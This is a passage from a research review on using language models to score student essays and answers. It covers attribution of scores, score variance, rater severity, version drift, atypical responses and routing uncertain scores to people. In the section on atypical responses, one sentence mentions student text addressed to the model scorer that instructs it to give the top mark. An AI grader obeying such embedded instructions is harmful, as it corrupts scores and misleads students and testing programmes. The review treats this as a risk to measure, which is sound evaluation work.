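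This kind of test requires a rule for what counts as mentioning the influence. The phrase "in line with the examples above", for example, might or might not count as mentioning that their order mattered. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) leaves the test out for this reason, and instead corrupts the written reasoning and measures how far the probability of the original answer falls. Suppose a model writes that a response names both the process and its cause, then gives the score 3 a probability of 0.90. The investigator changes the reasoning to say that the cause is missing. If the probability drops to 0.30, the measured fall is 0.60. If it stays at 0.90, the score does not depend on that statement.

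A large drop shows that the score depends on the written reasoning, but it doesn't show what led the model to write that reasoning. In Turpin and colleagues' experiment, the order of the options could have shaped the reasoning. To explain a reasoning model's score, an investigator has to connect the examples to the reasoning and the reasoning to the score. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* addresses part of this by tracing the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, to sentences in its reasoning and in any documents it received. The method learns which attention heads to rely on from the effects of deleting text, then predicts the effects of new deletions about as well as methods that run many deletions for each answer.

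The order of the score and the reasons also matters. Casabianca and colleagues prompted GPT-4 for a score followed by three short reasons. A language model computes each token from the text before it, so reasons written after a score cannot have caused it. They may reflect the same internal judgement as the score, or they may justify a number the model has already produced. Asking for the reasons first at least allows them to affect the score.

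Content experts judged GPT-4's reasons accurate for 65% of the responses they reviewed. They were judging whether the reasons were true, not whether they caused the scores. An essay may lack a clear thesis but have received a 2 because it was short. Bueno and colleagues came closer to testing causes. They found that SHAP generally identified influential sentences better than language models did, but the models listed those sentences in response to a separate prompt, not alongside a score.

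An investigator could directly test the reasons a model gives for its scores with the corrupted-label control, which puts wrong scores on the examples and leaves the target response unchanged. If the wrong scores change the target's score from 3 to 2, the response cannot be the cause. If the model cites only the response to justify both scores, its explanations omit the cause of the difference.

Even so, written reasons can help experts decide whether a score is defensible. An expert who reads "gives no cause" can check the response to see whether that is true, and a false reason is grounds for having a person rescore it. Casabianca and colleagues recommend having experts analyse many such reasons as part of the evidence for a scoring system. Testing programmes may already have expert notes on the exemplars they use to train raters, which they can compare with the model's reasons. The comparison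 can reveal that a model misreads the rubric, even if it cannot show why a particular response got its score.

### How much scores vary when nothing changes

If a score changes by less than the typical difference between runs of the same prompt, an investigator cannot attribute the change to an example without averaging over many runs.

Setting the temperature to zero does not always remove this variation. Casabianca and colleagues found that, at temperature zero, a fine-tuned Llama model gave the same scores every time but GPT-4 did not. They do not report how often GPT-4's scores changed. Small numerical differences in how a shared service processes requests can change which token is most likely.

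Sunkavalli (2026) measured this variation on a much larger scale in *LLM Judges as Raters*. Twelve models scored 977 practice essays in Portuguese for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and eleven of them also scored 1,400 essays by American students. Each model scored every essay at least three times at a temperature of 0.7. The study involved 110,571 model calls, including those for checks and follow-up experiments.

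On ENEM's scale of 0 to 1,000, the variance between repeated scores of the same essay by the same model was 1,877 on average. That is a standard deviation of 43 points. An attribution found by leave-one-out is the difference between two scores, so its standard deviation would be

√(2 × 1,877) = 61 points

if the investigator ran each prompt once. About one difference in twenty would be larger than 120 points even if the example had no effect. To reduce that 95% margin to 20 points, the investigator would need about 36 runs of each prompt.

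Testing several examples makes false findings more likely. Suppose a prompt contains eight examples, none of which affects the score. If the investigator runs the full prompt once, then runs it once with each example removed in turn, the largest of the eight apparent effects will average about 100 points, and a report that named only the "most influential example" would be describing random variation.

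The same variation does little harm when a model only has to tell essays apart. Differences between essays on the same question had a variance of 13,716, compared with 1,877 from repeated scoring. Real differences between essays therefore account for about 13,716 / (13,716 + 1,877), or 0.88, of the variance. A model can be reliable enough to rank students even if its scores vary too much to explain one student's score from single runs.

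Setting the temperature to zero removed between 38% and 100% of the variance in scores, depending on the model, and made one model fully repeatable. For the model that improved least, the standard deviation was still almost 80% of its earlier value. An investigator can avoid most sampling variation by calculating the expected score from the model's output probabilities, if the provider supplies them and the model does not reason before scoring.

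Scores also vary with the wording of the instructions. When Sunkavalli reworded the English rubric, about one in five pairs of models switched order in the ranking from harshest to most lenient, compared with only about one in twenty in Portuguese. If an example's effect disappears when the investigator rewords an instruction, the finding applies only to the original wording.

### What the rater audit found

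Sunkavalli's study, a single-author preprint, audits the models as raters, using measures that testing organisations developed for people. Sunkavalli fixed the protocol before the main data collection, but the public copy went online afterwards, so readers have to rely on the author's own records for the timing.

The models differed most in severity, the tendency to score high or low overall. On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 70B's average score was 30 points above the human reference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 189 points below it. Correlations with human scores would not have revealed this 219-point range, because they were between 0.47 and 0.56 for all twelve models. The human scores came from websites that mark practice essays, and nobody knows how accurate they are. This makes the distance between any model and the "correct" score uncertain, but not the distance between two models.

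On the American essays, the two trained human raters' averages differed by 1% of the scale or less, while the gap between the highest and lowest of the eleven models' averages was 15% to 33% of the scale. Comparing the extremes of eleven models with only two people exaggerates the contrast, but the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters when measured by standard deviation.

Severity does not necessarily distort an attribution. If a model scores every essay 100 points too low, with or without an example, the error cancels out when the investigator subtracts one score from the other. But severity can vary between essays. Compared with a human rater, the models were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones in two of the four sets of American essays, showed no such pattern in a third, and were harsher on weak essays in the fourth. An example's effect may also differ between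 strong and weak essays, so an investigator should measure it on both.

Halo is the tendency to let a general impression affect separate scores for qualities such as grammar and organisation. In the planned comparison, the models appeared to show at least as much halo as trained raters, but it used Portuguese essays for the models and English essays for the raters. When Sunkavalli compared models and people on the same English essays, no model showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved.

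Because of the halo effect, an attribution for a grammar score may instead explain the model's general impression of the essay. Huang and colleagues' experiment with grammar and vocabulary directions also suggested this. In Sunkavalli's follow-up test, scoring each quality in a separate call roughly halved the halo effect in six cheaper models, so separate calls should also make attributions for individual qualities easier to interpret.

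Repeated scoring made the models more consistent but not more accurate. Even after averaging three scores per essay, the best model had a larger error than a second human rater on three of the four American sets. Similarly, more attribution runs give a more precise estimate of how an example affects this model, but they cannot show that the effect is allowed under the rubric.

### When the model changes

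Providers often replace one version of a model with another. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of versions on the same Portuguese essays:

| Change of version | Change in average score, out of 1,000 | 90% interval for change in QWK |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
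| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

All five changes in average score were larger than chance would explain. Agreement with human scores also changed in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had predicted that it would stay the same while severity changed. All the models ran on one commercial platform, so some of the differences may come from its software rather than the models.

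If a school moved from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, its average score would fall by 133 points even if its students wrote just as well as before. An explanation based on the old version, such as "the third example lowers scores by 40 points", might also stop being true. The audit did not measure the effects of examples, so it does not show whether this would happen. If the new version scored every essay 133 points lower, with or without the third example, the example would still lower scores by 40 points.

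Trinh and colleagues provide more direct evidence that attributions can change with the model. They fine-tuned each of their three models on documents that included half of the cybersecurity passages, then compared each attribution method's rankings of the passages before and after. On their measure, identical rankings score 1, and two random orders of six passages would average about 0.33. The results ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, so some rankings agreed barely more than random orders would. Some of the disagreement may come from the methods rather than the models. ContextCite, for example, uses random deletions and could rank the passages differently on a second run. The fine-tuning also taught the models the passages' content, which an ordinary update might not do.

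Anyone who relies on an attribution should therefore record the exact model version and repeat the measurement after an update. Sunkavalli found that rescoring 20 fixed essays would usually detect four of the five changes in severity, but detecting the smallest, −19 points, required about 100 essays. This check would miss a change in an example's effect if the average score stayed the same. To detect that, the tester would have to score the same essays with and without the example on both versions.

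Repeating the measurement may also become impossible. During the audit, the platform withdrew Sunkavalli's access to Claude Sonnet 4 after the model had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score the American ones. If a student appeals a score from a model that is no longer available, nobody can delete an example and run the prompt again. Casabianca and colleagues note that testing organisations have more control when they host a model themselves. Saving a copy of the model and its software would also let them test an explanation months after giving the score.

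## How do language models score atypical responses?

In recent tests, language models have made two opposite mistakes with atypical responses. They give some credit to answers that deserve none, and they reject good answers that don't look like the expected one. But few researchers have compared an atypical response with an ordinary one that deserves the same score, so it is usually unclear whether the response's unusual form caused the mistake.

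### What should happen to an atypical response

Atypical responses have little in common except that they are rare. It helps to sort them by how a good scoring system would treat them:

| Kind of response | Examples | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Worthless | An essay on the wrong topic, a copy of the question, random letters | Lowest score |
| Not covered by the rubric | An answer in another language, a very short answer, a memorised passage | A person applies the test's policy |
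| Good in an unusual form | A rare but valid method, a non-standard dialect | The same score as an ordinary answer of equal quality |

The right treatment also depends on what the test is meant to measure. "El sol calienta el agua y se evapora" gives both the process and the cause that the puddle rubric requires, but in Spanish. It might get a 3 on a science test but could not on a test of written English. "Molecules at the surface pick up energy from the sunlight and fly off into the air" should get a 3 on either test, although it never mentions evaporation or vapour. When a language model does the scoring, a response can also be atypical because it contains text addressed to the scorer, such as an instruction to give the top mark.

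### Flags and the cost of their errors

Older scoring engines don't have to score every response. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) describes how e-rater withholds a score when an advisory flag marks a response as unscorable. ETS also uses a second human rater when scores differ by more than a set amount. Flags for copying and topic could work without measuring the quality of the response. The first could measure how much of the text matches the question, and the second could compare the vocabulary with that of other answers.

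If an atypical response isn't flagged, it can get the wrong score. Casabianca and colleagues give the example of a response that deserves a 0 but gets a 2. A false flag usually leads only to a human reading and some delay. Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses are atypical, and the system flags 80 of them along with 2% of the ordinary ones. People then have to read 278 responses, 198 of them ordinary, and 20 atypical responses still get a machine score.

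If the engine gives every flagged response a 0 instead of sending it to a person, a false flag could fail a student who wrote a good answer in an unusual way. Automatic zeros are therefore safe only for flags that are almost never applied to good responses.

### GPT-4 on three writing tests

Casabianca and colleagues put their rule for atypical responses in the prompt. They had GPT-4 score 1,581 responses to 14 writing questions from the GRE (for graduate school), Praxis Core (for future teachers) and the TOEFL. They set the temperature to zero and gave no in-context examples. They told GPT-4 to give a 0 to any answer that was off topic or "wholly insufficient", regardless of the rubric. They also told it to give a 0 if the answer would frustrate a high-school English teacher, which could penalise a language learner who makes a sound argument in clumsy sentences.

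The researchers did not analyse how these rules worked. In the published breakdown of 246 TOEFL responses, GPT-4 gave no zeros, which could mean that none was off topic or that the rules had little effect. What the study does show is how well GPT-4 scored the samples as a whole:

| QWK with human ratings | GPT-4 | e-rater |
|---|---|---|
| GRE | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Praxis Core | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| TOEFL | 0.55 | 0.60 |

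The comparison favours e-rater, because only e-rater had learned from human ratings. In later trials, adding in-context examples brought no large improvement.

On the GRE and Praxis, GPT-4's median score was one point above the human rating for responses rated 1, 2 or 3, and one point below it for those rated 6. E-rater's median matched the human rating at every level except 6. If GPT-4 scores a worthless essay as it scores other very weak ones, it will typically give a 2 to an essay that deserves a 1. Casabianca and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too weak to justify reporting GPT-4's scores on these tests unless a programme combined them with e-rater scores or human ratings.

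### Off-topic, padded and misspelled answers

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested atypical responses more directly. They altered 545 answers to a situational judgement test, which asks students how they would handle problems such as a dispute between the leaders of a group project. The test measures skills such as collaboration, so spelling and style should not affect the score. Models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series identified features of each answer, and a regression fitted to human ratings turned these features into a score from 1 to 5.

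| Change to the answer | Average score | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Sentence added naming the skill tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Sentence added restating the scenario | 3.12 | +0.01 |
| Stock phrase added about being respectful and non-judgemental | 3.28 | +0.16 |
| 30% of characters altered at random | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| 40% of characters altered | 2.24 | −0.70 |
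| 50% of characters altered | 1.70 | −1.28 |
| Rewritten at a reading level of grade 3.2 | 2.89 | −0.19 |
| Rewritten at a reading level of grade 13.2 | 3.22 | +0.10 |
| Moved to another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Moved to a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

The effect size is roughly the change in average score divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By that measure, padding had almost no effect, and repeating the answer lowered the score. Walsh and Ivan contrast this with an earlier scorer, also built on a neural language model, that raised the scores of repeated essays by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale.

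Scores fell far more for off-topic answers, but most of these answers still scored above the minimum. The system gave the lowest score to 3.7% of the original answers, 13.2% of answers moved to another question on the same skill, and 35.0% of answers moved to a question on a different skill. Some of the remaining credit may be fair, since an answer about one group project can show collaboration even when the question was about another. Walsh and Ivan had no human ratings of the altered answers, so they couldn't check whether it was. Because some off-topic answers scored above the minimum, they recommend separate flags for unusual responses.

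Two of the smaller effects deserve attention despite their small averages. Adding the stock phrase raised the average score and reduced the standard deviation from 1.17 to 1.02, so weak answers probably gained the most. This would benefit students who have memorised a phrase but have little else to say. Reading level also had a steady effect. The most complex rewrites scored 0.33 points higher on average than the simplest, though the simplest were shorter and may have lost some content.

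Walsh and Ivan work for Acuity Insights, which administers the test, and they studied only one system. That system's regression was trained on 26,571 human-rated answers, so a model that scores from a prompt alone may be less robust.

In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model, science questions with reference answers, a rubric and students' answers. When it had five labels to choose from, the model often marked irrelevant answers as partially correct. An irrelevant answer may share many words with the reference answer, and graded examples could make this error more common if they encourage the model to look for keywords.

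Qwen handled empty answers better. When Deng and colleagues replaced students' answers with fixed text such as "I don't know", Qwen rejected more than 90% of them. But when the answer was only the word "solution", Qwen sometimes worked out a correct explanation from the reference answer and credited the student with it.

Models can also give fairly high ratings when the question makes no sense. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025) describes a competition whose organisers made questions nonsensical by shuffling their words, replacing them with random text or attaching them to the wrong reading material. When other language models tried to answer these questions, the baseline grader's average rating fell only from 65 to 49 out of 100. Some of those ratings may have been right, because some of the answering models noticed the problem and responded accordingly.

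### Good answers in an unusual form

The clearest evidence on good but unusual answers comes from Rori, a mathematics tutor that students in several African countries use through WhatsApp. Rori's rule-based grader sometimes rejected correct answers in live use. One question asked for the missing number in 1/5 × 2/3 = _/15. The grader rejected "2/15" because the expected answer was "2".

Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Love Edge Cases in Formative Math Assessment*, published 53,000 answers from Rori in a dataset called AMMORE. They then removed the easy ones, such as correct answers identical to the expected text. That left 4,463 hard-to-grade answers, of which 1,528 were correct. They compared several graders with human judgement, using GPT-4o for the language-model versions:

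| Grader | Correct answers marked wrong | Wrong answers marked correct |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text matching | 61% | 1% |
| Rules for text and algebra | 7% | 3% |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 15% | 2% |
| GPT-4o, with examples of correct answers | 19% | 1% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 6% | 2% |
| Rules first, then GPT-4o without examples | 5% | 3% |

Without reasoning, GPT-4o was much more likely to reject a correct answer than to accept a wrong one, and it rejected about twice as many correct answers as the rules did. The examples made it even stricter. Reasoning step by step removed most of these errors but introduced a few new ones. In one case, GPT-4o miscalculated the value of a digit, treated the answer key as wrong, and rejected the correct option a student had picked.

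Other disagreements were about how strictly to mark, and a strict teacher might have agreed with GPT-4o. It rejected "À" in place of the option "A", which people accepted as a slip on a phone keyboard. It also rejected "=6+6 =12" as an answer to 3² + 3¹, because the working was wrong even though the total was right.

These errors matter more when a tutor uses many answers to judge what a student knows. Henkel and colleagues estimated that, for 6.9% of students, rule-based grading led to the wrong conclusion about whether they had mastered the lessons they completed. When GPT-4o graded the answers using step-by-step reasoning, the figure was 2.6%.

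For longer mathematical work, how a language model scores an alternative method depends a lot on its instructions. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the prompt for writing rubrics allows an alternative method only if the official solution mentions it. The grading rules in *RefGrader* (2025) accept alternatives but give no credit for an incomplete alternative step, even if its central idea is right. *QED-Nano* (2026) is more generous and tells the grader to match each step of a different valid method to the rubric item that serves the same purpose.

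A solution that uses a rare method can still lose marks when the grader misreads a small error. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a geometry proof that took a valid coordinate approach but mislabelled one point. The automatic grader treated every later step that relied on that point as unjustified. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) also reports that its first prompt was too harsh on partly correct ideas, and compares it with a more liberal prompt that credits valid mathematics despite imperfect notation or wording.

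Writing in a second language raises a similar problem. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, had five open models score essays with no examples in the prompt. On 6,482 essays by learners of English, the best model, Llama-3.1-70B, scored grammar 1.04 points lower than people did on a five-point scale, while the gap for cohesion was only 0.12. The prompt did not say that the writers were learners, so the model may have applied a standard meant for native speakers. People who mark learners' essays may also forgive errors that don't obscure the meaning.

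None of these studies isolates the effect of dialect. One could test it by having speakers of a dialect rewrite standard-English answers without changing their content, then comparing the scores. Any difference would need careful interpretation, because dialect can also suggest who the writer is. Hardy gives an example in which ChatGPT wrote different feedback on identical work when the student's stated race changed, though a single example can't show how often this happens.

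### Unfamiliar, badly written or simply extreme?

A language model might give an unusual response the wrong score because it has seen nothing like it for this task. The model might instead reward fluent writing, which would help a polished off-topic essay and hurt a clumsily written correct answer. Or it might compress its scores towards the middle of the scale, so that worthless responses would score too high and excellent ones too low, whether or not they were unusual.

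Compression is the best documented of these. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which model judges avoided extreme ratings. GPT-4's medians on the GRE and Praxis look like compression too, but part of this pattern would appear even if GPT-4's scores were as spread out as the human ones. If two sets of scores have the same spread and a correlation of 0.8, responses that people score two standard deviations below the mean will average only 1.6 below it in the model's scores. E-rater's medians matched the same human ratings at the lower levels, so errors in those ratings can't fully explain the pattern, but random errors in GPT-4's scores could.

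Comparing the spread of the human and model scores avoids this problem. On American school essays scored from 1 to 6, Kucia and colleagues found that the human scores had a standard deviation of 1.01. Llama-3.1-70B's scores had a standard deviation of 0.72 when the prompt only named the scale and 0.91 when it included the full rubric. For the learners' grammar scores, the standard deviation was 0.69 for the human scores, compared with 0.54 for the model's scores with a short prompt and 0.37 with the full rubric.

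Not all of these gaps are compression, because errors by human raters widen the spread of their scores. If errors made up 20% of the variance in human scores, a perfect scorer's standard deviation would be √0.8, or about 0.89, times the human one. That would explain a standard deviation of 0.91 against a human 1.01, but not 0.37 against 0.69. Older engines can also compress scores. On the TOEFL responses, the published percentages imply a standard deviation of 0.69 for e-rater and 0.83 for GPT-4.

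Scored examples may reduce compression. *MADRAG* (2026) tested a system that retrieves scored essays and has several model instances debate the score. On essays that at least one person had given the lowest or highest possible score, the system's average error was about 1 point, compared with more than 1.5 for versions without retrieved essays or debate. Debate alone helped much less than the retrieved essays did.

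To separate the three explanations, an investigator needs ordinary responses as well as atypical ones. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of errors:

| Response | Unfamiliarity | Fluency | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-written essay on the wrong topic | Wrong in either direction | Too high | Too high |
| Excellent answer, rare method, well written | Too low | About right | Too low |
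| Excellent answer, usual method, badly written | About right | Too low | Too low |
| Excellent answer, usual method, well written | About right | About right | Too low |

The last row is the control. If a conventional, well-written answer loses as many points as one with a rare method, the method isn't the cause. The investigator could also measure the probability the model assigns to the text of each response. If unfamiliarity affects scoring, then among equally well-written responses that deserve the same score, the less probable ones should have larger scoring errors.

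Existing results suggest different causes in different tasks. Unfamiliarity best fits the AMMORE errors, because right-or-wrong grading has no middle score to compress towards and most of the answers contain little prose. But Henkel and colleagues removed the most ordinary correct answers, so their results lack the control row.

Fluency seems to matter more in proofs. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, 16 of the 20 largest grading disagreements involved proofs with sophisticated presentation and fundamental errors in logic. Because these cases were chosen for their large disagreements, they don't show how common the problem is. Walsh and Ivan's results suggest that fluency has a limited effect, because a well-written answer lost most of its credit when they moved it to a question on a different skill. Compression doesn't explain the harsh grammar scores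 for language learners, because a full-point drop in the average is a shift of the whole scale.

### Sending doubtful scores to a person

If a model is less certain about the responses it scores wrongly, a testing programme can have people score the responses it is uncertain about. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) compares three signs of uncertainty: disagreement between repeated runs, the confidence the model states, and the probability it gives to its verdict. Larger models were more accurate, but their confidence did not become a correspondingly better predictor of whether they were right. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026) notes that many other measures of uncertainty require access to the model's internals.

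The programme also needs a referral threshold. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier method by Funayama and colleagues that uses a trial dataset to set the threshold so that errors among the automatic scores stay within a chosen limit.

*CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) first corrects the model's confidence by temperature scaling, which divides the model's logits by a number chosen using scored data. Dividing by 2, for example, turns a probability of 0.95 on a yes-or-no item into 0.81. The system scores only the responses for which the model's corrected confidence is high. Teachers score the rest, and the system learns from their corrections. On three datasets, it scored 35% to 65% of responses automatically with a QWK of at least 0.80.

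Deng and colleagues ran Qwen ten times on each answer and withheld the score if too few runs agreed. Raising the required agreement from 55% to 95% had these effects:

| | Scored automatically | Accuracy of those scores |
|---|---|---|
| Two labels, 55% agreement | 98.2% | 77.4% |
| Two labels, 95% agreement | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Five labels, 55% agreement | 92.8% | 59.3% |
| Five labels, 95% agreement | 54% | 64.1% |

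With two labels, about 22 of every 100 answers got a wrong automatic score under the looser rule. The stricter rule sent 13 more answers to a person, which caught 6 of those errors and left 16. Qwen gave those 16 answers the same wrong label in nearly every run.

AMMORE also shows that a model's scores can be consistent yet differ from people's. Over ten runs on 100 answers, GPT-4o's scores without examples were almost perfectly consistent, with a kappa of 0.90 (kappa is like QWK, but without the extra penalty for large disagreements). Its agreement with people was only 0.62 to 0.70. A grader that always rejects a particular kind of correct answer will look certain, because repeated runs reveal only the errors that vary between them.

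Good calibration on ordinary responses does little to prevent confident errors on atypical ones. Suppose a trial set of 1,000 responses includes ten off-topic essays, and the model gives all ten a wrong score with 95% confidence. If its confidence is accurate for the other 990, its average confidence will exceed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. The programme would therefore trust the model's confidence and never refer such essays to a person.

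A second scorer of a different kind may catch some of these errors. In the TOEFL sample, GPT-4 and e-rater gave the same score to half the responses and differed by one point on another 47%. The other 3%, about eight responses, had a larger gap, and GPT-4 gave six of those a 1 where e-rater gave a 3. A person could read those eight quickly, and some may have been atypical. Referring every disagreement to a person would mean rereading half the sample. Two language models with similar training may be less useful as a pair, because both could misscore a polished off-topic essay in the same way.

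A programme could test whether any of these methods catches atypical responses by planting some whose correct treatment it already knows, as ETS does with pre-scored responses to check its human raters. If the system referred 80 of 100 planted off-topic essays to a person, its estimated detection rate would be 80%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. The programme would also need a separate set of good answers in unusual forms, because a system that catches off-topic essays may still reject a correct answer it has never seen.

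## How do examples change the score of an atypical response?

A scored example of an off-topic essay may lead a model to give other off-topic essays low scores, but it may also lead the model to mark down good answers because they are unusual. Casabianca and colleagues note that researchers have not thoroughly studied how sensitive language models are to atypical responses when scoring. Experiments on learning from examples give some idea of what to expect, but most use mathematical functions or nonsense labels instead of essays.

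### Three predictions

The puddle prompt from the first section has two examples, "It soaks into the road because the road is dry" with a 1 and "The sun warms the water until it evaporates" with a 3. Suppose a student writes "It leaves as a gas because the road is hot". The answer gives both the process and the cause, so it deserves a 3, but its wording is closest to the example with a 1. If its expected score is 2.4 without examples, there are three simple predictions for its score with them:

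| How the model uses the examples | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Falls back on what it learned in training | About 2.4 |
| Copies the score of the most similar example | Close to 1 |
| Applies the rule that the examples imply | Close to 3 |

A real model may do some of each. Two examples also fit many rules, so a model that looks for a rule could pick a bad one, such as giving a 3 to any answer that mentions the sun.

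A response can be unlike the examples without being unlike the model's training data. An essay about football has little in common with scored answers about puddles, but the training data probably include thousands of articles about football. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) points out that the training data of large models are such a complex mixture that it is hard to measure how far a text is from them. The paper hypothesises that high perplexity, meaning that the model assigns a text a low probability, can indicate this distance. High perplexity might identify random letters or a rare proof, but a fluent essay on the wrong topic would have normal perplexity.

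It also matters whether the inputs or the task has changed. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes a common assumption called covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same. An unusual answer scored with the same rubric fits this description. Most of the theory, including that paper's, studies changes to the task instead, which are more like giving the model a new rubric.

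### Small models trained from scratch

In small models, the result depends heavily on how varied the training tasks were. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analysed a one-layer model that learns linear regression from examples. Each task has a list of weights, which is a point in a many-dimensional space. A model trained on tasks from a single subspace, such as one plane, failed on tasks outside it, but one trained on several subspaces could handle tasks from the unseen regions between them.

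*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* describes a sharp change from memorising to generalising as training tasks become more diverse. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) varied the diversity and redundancy of training examples for small networks and 530 people. They tested whether each learner applied a rule to new cases or recalled old ones, and found that people and networks responded in very similar ways.

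*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) gives a limit on how bad the errors can get:

error on new tasks ≤ M × error on training tasks

M is the largest ratio between how common a task is in the test and how common it was in training. If a task makes up 10% of the test but made up only 0.5% of training, M is at least 20. Under the formula, errors can grow as tasks become rarer in training, but they don't have to. Training on a wider spread of tasks lowers M for rare tasks but increases error on common ones.

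Training a model on the parts of a task separately may not be enough for it to learn the whole task. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) trained models on straight lines of the form a + bx. One was trained on constants and slopes only separately, and another on several combinations of them. Both made much larger errors than a model with ordinary training, even on lines with coefficients of the usual size.

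A model can respond to examples and still rely on what it learned in training. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Qixun Wang, Yifei Wang and colleagues (2024) gave a GPT-2 model examples of functions that were not in its training data. The model behaved as if it took a type of function it had already learned and adjusted it to fit the examples. If it had learned several types, it tended to use the one with the lowest error. A scorer that worked this way would apply whichever marking standard from its training best fitted the examples, and might have no standard that fitted an unusual response.

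### Large pretrained models

Language models learn from far more varied data, so the small models' failures may not carry over to them. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) analyze theoretically how examples can help when an instruction is unlike any in training. Under their assumptions, an odd instruction shifts the odds between possible tasks by a fixed amount, while the evidence from examples grows exponentially with their number. For instance, if the instruction makes the right task 100 times less likely and each example makes it three times more likely, five examples outweigh the instruction, because 3⁵ is 243. This holds only if the model learned the task in training. The result suggests that examples can make up for a strangely worded rubric, but it doesn't cover an atypical response.

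The most direct comparison of copying and rule use is older. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, used items with two features, only one of which determined the label. They left out one combination of features and asked the model to label it. The same design would work for essays:

| | Topic | Writing | Score |
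|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Right | Fluent | 4 |
| Example | Right | Clumsy | 4 |
| Example | Wrong | Clumsy | 1 |
| Target | Wrong | Fluent | ? |

Topic alone separates the 4s from the 1, so a model that applies the simplest rule would give the target a 1. If the model instead scores by overall similarity, the target is equally close to the fluent example with a 4 and the off-topic example with a 1. The model would then give each score about half the time, for an expected score of 2.5.

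Chan and colleagues found that small models trained from scratch learned from examples in the prompt by relying entirely on similarity to those examples, rather than on a rule. They also tested pretrained language models, using words for shapes and colours as the features and nonsense words as the labels. A model with 70 billion parameters partly followed the rule, a 7-billion model did so less, and a 1-billion model relied on similarity. A small model also followed the rule after it was trained on sequences that required one.

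The 70-billion-parameter model tended to classify by colour regardless of the examples, so Chan and colleagues compared its answers with those it gave when neither feature predicted the label better than the other. An essay test would need the same control, since a model may favour fluent essays whatever the examples show. Leaving out the clumsy essay with a 4 would provide this control, because topic and fluency would then predict the scores equally well.

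The trend with size suggests that today's larger models may rely more on rules, but these results are four years old and don't cover models that reason before they answer.

Copying seems to be strongest when an example is nearly identical to the target. *Z-ICL* (2022) put the test sentence itself among the examples, with either the right or the wrong label, and the models copied that label in most cases. Few off-topic essays will have such a close match in the prompt, but a response that copies the question or uses a memorised template might closely resemble an example and receive that example's score.

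Examples may do little to help a model tell good responses from bad when none of them is similar to the response being scored. Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, studied four language models and found that the models mainly learned from examples which labels to use and in what format. The examples only marginally improved the models' ability to tell the classes apart, unless the researchers chose examples similar in meaning to the target. However, choosing similar examples could reduce the variety of labels in the prompt.

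Similar material does not always help either. In *Why does in-context learning fail sometimes?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 answer science questions with more or less relevant material in the prompt. More relevant material improved its answers to multiple-choice questions but worsened its answers to open questions. GPT-4 was answering questions, not grading answers, so this is only a reason to be cautious about choosing the most similar example.

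A model should still be able to make some use of its examples when it scores an unusual response, because the lookup that Gao and Gao traced depends on repeated labels rather than on how familiar the response is.

### Examples without a rubric

In *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models*, Poličar, Curk and colleagues (2025) had six language models grade written answers in a bioinformatics course at the University of Ljubljana. Teaching assistants graded 670 answers to the course's 36 questions, and the researchers compared the models' decisions with the assistants' on each rubric item. The usual prompt included the rubric and up to ten graded answers, chosen to satisfy different combinations of rubric items. Five models matched the assistants on 85% to 90% of decisions, and the smallest, Llama-8B, on 75%.

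The researchers then removed either the rubric or the examples. The models were stricter with only the rubric and too lenient with only the examples. Their scoring was closest to the assistants' when they had both. These biases had little effect on accuracy, and most differences in accuracy between the three prompts were not statistically significant.

Examples alone worked well enough for simpler questions but much worse for hard and open-ended ones. Poličar and colleagues suggest that most answers to a simple question resemble one of the examples, while answers to harder questions vary too much for ten examples to cover. If so, a response unlike any example would tend to get too high a score when the prompt has no rubric. They did not test this by measuring how similar each answer was to the examples.

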